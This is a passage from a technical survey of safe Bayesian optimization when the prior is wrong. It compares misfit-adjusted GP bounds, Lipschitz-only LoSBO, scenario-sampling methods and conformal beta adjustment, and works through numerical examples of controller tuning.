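where g has an RKHS norm of at most B and the misfit u is never larger than ε in either direction. The measurements then contain u as well as noise. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the n measurements, and the length of its weight vector is at most σ(x)/s, so the misfit can shift the mean by at most ε√n·σ(x)/s. Allowing for the misfit at x itself gives the lower bound

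μ(x) − (β + ε√n/s)·σ(x) − ε

If ε and the noise standard deviation s are both 0.1, the misfit adds 1 to β after one test, 4.5 after 20 tests and 10 after 100. In the example with a single observation of 1.5, a noise level of 0.1 and β = 2, the first step shrinks from 0.66 to 0.43 lengthscales.

The protection fails if u exceeds ε anywhere. An ε of 0.1 covers a small ripple but not a controller that abruptly becomes unstable, and data from the safe region cannot distinguish the two. Existing theory offers little help. In a review of work on misspecified kernels, Fiedler and colleagues found that the guarantees for GP regression have the wrong form for safe optimization and that the optimization methods may test unsafe settings.

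Tighter bounds can pay for some of the widening. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, compute the exact worst case, which is the lowest value at x of any function that fits the measurements and respects a norm bound B and a bound G on the size of the noise vector. For any noise parameter s, a valid multiplier is given by

β² = B² + G²/s² − rᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹r

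where r is again the vector of measurements minus their prior means. Choosing the s that gives the tightest bound at each setting yields the exact worst case. The last term is the part of the allowance that the data have already used up.

Without noise, a norm bound of 2 and a measurement of 1.5 give β = 1.32 instead of 2. The first step then grows from 0.67 to 0.91 lengthscales under the same assumption. The noise doesn't have to be random or independent, so G can include the misfit u at the tested settings. The bound still requires a known kernel for g and correct values of B and G, and it allows only one measurement per setting.

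The engineer could also use the formula to detect a wrong prior. If the search keeps the shorter step of 0.67, the exact lower bound at its edge is 0.41. A reading there between 0 and 0.41 would be safe but would still prove that the norm exceeds 2, and the engineer could stop. If the search takes the longer step instead, the exact bound at the edge is 0, so only a violation there could show that the norm exceeds 2.

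### A limit on slope

Fiedler and colleagues argue that the safety of an algorithm should rest only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and judge. The RKHS norm fails this test, and measurements yield only a lower bound on it. Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), uses a Lipschitz constant L, the most that q can change per unit of distance, and a limit E on the measurement noise. After a reading y at a tested setting, LoSBO certifies every setting at distance d for which

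y − E − L·d ≥ 0

The guarantee holds because the true value at the tested setting is at least y − E, and q can fall by at most L·d between that setting and the new one. If L and E are correct, it holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

The GP now only ranks the safe settings and no longer affects which settings count as safe, so the engineer can refit the kernel or lower β during the search without adding any risk. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* adapts the method to handle several constraints when tuning a car's steering, and refits the GP hyperparameters during the search.

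An underestimated slope causes the same failure as an overestimated lengthscale. Suppose the engineer assumes a slope of 1, and a noise-free test gives q = 1.5. LoSBO then certifies as safe every setting within 1.5 of the test. If the true slope is 2, q can be as low as 1.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −1.5 at the farthest of these settings. With the correct slope, the safe set would have extended only 0.75 from the test.

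The slope limit L has to hold at the steepest place in the domain, even if q is nearly flat elsewhere. For the machine with a resonance, q is 1.5 at low speeds and then falls by 1 for every 0.1 of speed, reaching zero at 0.55, so the correct L is 10. With this value, LoSBO can go from the seed at 0.2 to 0.35, then to 0.50, where q is 0.5, and then to 0.55, exactly at the safety limit. If L is wrongly set to 5, LoSBO can go straight from 0.2 to 0.50. There it reads q = 0.5 and treats every speed up to 0.60 as safe, although q is −0.5 at 0.60. The two readings so far differ by 1 over a distance of 0.3, an average slope of 3.3, so they are consistent with the wrong assumption.

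No finite L is valid if q jumps when the machine fails, for example because the experimenters record a fixed penalty for a crash. A continuous measurement, such as the largest deviation from a path, is more suitable, but it can still rise very steeply near instability.

**Experiments with known slopes.** Fiedler and colleagues also ran LoSBO, and SafeOpt with β = 2, on the same 100 functions of norm 10 that they had used to test wrong norm bounds. The middle row gives the earlier result for the correct bound.

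| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm bound | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

The worst function's violation rate matches the 2,862 violations in 10,000 runs of the single-function experiment, so that experiment apparently used the hardest of the hundred functions. The usual β = 2 is much less dangerous for a typical function, but an engineer cannot know in advance which kind of function describes the machine.

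LoSBO had no safety violations, as its proof guarantees, because the researchers set its slope bound 10 percent above the largest slope of the true function. Its performance is more informative. LoSBO chooses its tests with β = 2, which is far too optimistic for functions of norm 10, but this optimism helps exploration without affecting safety. When the GP's lengthscale was four times too long, LoSBO's performance dropped less than that of SafeOpt with theoretical bounds. When the lengthscale was a fifth of the true one, both methods' performance dropped more.

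LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores poorly in some cases, although they did not encounter any.

Estimating the slope L during the search is unsuitable because the measurements it requires must themselves be safe. Stenger and colleagues suggest using a sensitivity analysis or a simulation instead. With a simulation, the guarantee again depends on the simulator, though only through the slope. A constant offset between simulator and machine no longer matters, but a simulator that omits delays may underestimate how steep the approach to instability is.

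### Bounds from random samples

Another group of methods derives the bounds from computer-generated samples instead of a formula. These methods use the scenario approach, which draws many random cases, finds the tightest limits that contain all of them, and gives a proven guarantee on how likely a new case from the same distribution is to fall outside.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* applies this to measurement noise. In each round, the algorithm draws noise samples and takes the largest as the noise limit for that round. The multiplier is the known norm of the function plus a term for the combined size of these limits. The method needs a safe seed, a kernel whose RKHS contains the reward and every constraint, the RKHS norm of each of these functions, and a program that can sample the actual noise.

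With one reward and one constraint, keeping the chance of underestimating the noise to 1 percent in each round, with 99 percent confidence over the whole run, takes about 720 samples in the first round and 1,370 in the twentieth. Generating these samples on a computer takes very little computation, but the resulting bounds can be wide. If the noise is Gaussian and the GP uses its true variance, 20 tests can add about 15 to β. In exchange for the wider bounds, the method allows noise that is heavy-tailed or varies between settings.

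The method does not protect against a wrong kernel or norm. If the noise sampler is too mild near instability, the noise limits will be too narrow there. The tests used synthetic functions and a simulated robot arm.

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, sample whole functions instead. This removes the need for a norm bound. The engineer chooses a set of basis functions and a probability distribution for their coefficients, and each round goes as follows:

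1. Draw random coefficients, which define one possible function.
2. Draw random noise for the past measurements and subtract it from them.
3. Change the coefficients as little as possible so that the function passes through the corrected measurements.
4. Repeat many times, and use the lowest and highest values at each setting as the bounds.

The method requires a finite list of candidate settings and a way to sample the noise. Its central assumption is that, after the measurements, the real q is distributed exactly like the sampled functions. The distribution can be heavy-tailed, and the basis can include functions with jumps, which standard GP kernels handle poorly. But if the engineer leaves jumps out, the bounds do not protect against them.

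The required number of sampled functions grows with the number of settings. For 1,000 settings, one reward and one constraint, the basic theorem requires about 83,000 functions to limit the probability of an error in any one round to 5 percent, at 99 percent confidence. Keeping the total probability of an error below 5 percent over 20 rounds by adding up the probabilities for each round would take about 1.7 million functions per round. Tokmak and colleagues also give a version that counts how many sampled functions touch the bounds, which can make the bounds tighter.

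They acknowledge that their sampled functions generally do not follow the Bayesian posterior, and that the guarantee depends on this modelling choice. In the one-observation example, suppose q is a draw from the GP with lengthscale 1, and the engineer samples from that same GP, using its kernel functions as the basis on a fine grid. At the setting whose correlation with the seed is 0.8, the sampled functions average 1.34, while the correct posterior mean is 1.20. The standard deviation is almost the same, 0.61 instead of 0.60. Making the smallest change to the coefficients therefore leaves the sampled functions too high near a good reading. Bounds that cover thousands of functions are much wider than two standard deviations, so this bias may rarely cause a violation.

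On a real Furuta pendulum, which swings from a rotating arm, the algorithm improved the controller over 20 rounds with no violations. This shows that the method can work on hardware, but 20 rounds are too few to confirm a failure probability of a few percent.

Other methods estimate an upper bound on the RKHS norm or the slope. Tokmak and colleagues describe the existing methods as either heuristic or valid only on average over random functions. A bound that is valid only on average may be too low for a particular machine even though it holds for most machines.

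### Raising β after a violation

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* accepts that the prior may be wrong and adjusts β according to what happens. The user sets the largest acceptable share α of unsafe trials. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* describes the method with a running score A, which changes after every trial:

A ← A + η(v − a)

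Here v is 1 if the trial violated the constraint and 0 if not, η is an update rate, and a is a target, set slightly below α in the example that follows. The multiplier β is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that contain a share A of a Gaussian. It is about 2 when the score A is 0.95 and 0 when A is 0 or less. When A is 1 or more, β is infinite and only settings already known to be safe remain eligible.

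The limit on violations doesn't depend on the kernel. Repeated violations push the score to 1, where the search can test only known safe settings until the score falls again. For T trials, the target is

a = (Tα − 1 − 1/η + A₁/η) / (T − 1)

where A₁ is the starting score. This choice keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below α. The safe seed must really be safe, and the engineer must see every violation.

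With 100 trials, α = 10 percent, η = 0.5 and a starting β of 2, each safe trial lowers the score by 0.045 and each violation raises it by 0.455. If the first trial is a violation, the search must stay at the seed for the next ten trials. If the search begins with ten safe trials, β falls to 0.68, and after 22 it reaches 0. The algorithm may then test any setting whose predicted q is at least 0, where the risk of a violation can reach 50 percent even if the model is correct. A violation at that point raises β only to 0.55.

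The method therefore takes more risk after a run of safe trials. This makes sense if the user can accept ten failures in a hundred trials, but it is wrong for a machine that a single violation would destroy. A smaller α doesn't solve the problem, because β can fall after safe trials only if Tα is greater than 1, which means the user has to accept at least one violation in the run. The rule also treats exceeding the limit by 0.01 the same as a crash.

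The method is better suited to repeated decisions with small, reversible harms. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* gives the example of a blood-pressure treatment that should not do much worse than standard care. Violations can't be observed directly, because nobody sees how a patient given the new treatment would have responded to standard care. The paper uses past data to calculate an upper bound on the outcome under standard care, and counts a violation if the new treatment falls too far below that bound. Because the bound is sometimes too low, the algorithm has to aim for a violation rate below the rate the user permits. If the past data come from a hospital with younger patients, reweighting the data can correct for age but not for differences that nobody recorded. The paper reports that violations stayed within the permitted rate in experiments with a chemical-reaction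 simulator and a set of film ratings.

### Using transferred knowledge only as a guide

The remaining option is to compute the safe set without simulators or earlier tasks. The algorithm fits one model of q only to measurements from the target machine, with cautious hyperparameters or a slope limit, and uses it to decide which settings it may test. A second model, which can use any simulator, old machine or meta-learned prior, chooses which of those settings to test next. A wrong task correlation or an optimistic prior mean in the second model then cannot lead the algorithm to classify a setting as safe.

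No published comparison seems to have tested this division with transferred data, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The closest evidence comes from LoSBO, which separates safety from exploration in the same way and stayed safe with a badly wrong GP. The target-only model still needs a lengthscale or a slope limit, and an error in that value causes safety violations as before. A misleading guide can also steer the search to places where the safety model is wrong, as a misleading prior for f can.

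The number of tests needed depends on the number of parameters. Suppose the optimum is five lengthscales from the seed, every reading on the way is 1.5, and each test certifies settings up to about 0.7 lengthscales away. A search that heads straight for the optimum needs about eight tests before it can try the optimum itself. With two parameters, a search that expands equally in every direction would need at least 50 tests to certify the whole disc out to that distance, so a good guide saves most of the tests. Full transfer could save those eight tests too. With a task correlation of 0.9 and a simulated q of 1.5, the joint model certifies the optimum before the machine leaves the seed.

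The engineer can still use transferred knowledge to remove settings from the safe set by requiring each setting to pass both the target-only model and the joint model. A simulator's false alarm at a tested setting can make neighbouring settings look safer in the joint model, but it doesn't affect the target-only model, which they must also pass. An overly pessimistic simulator could still block the only route to the optimum, which would lower performance but cause no damage.

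Under this rule, the search cannot reach regions beyond an unsafe gap. In Li and colleagues' Branin experiment, using the old data only as a guide would have pointed the search towards the second safe region but never let it enter.
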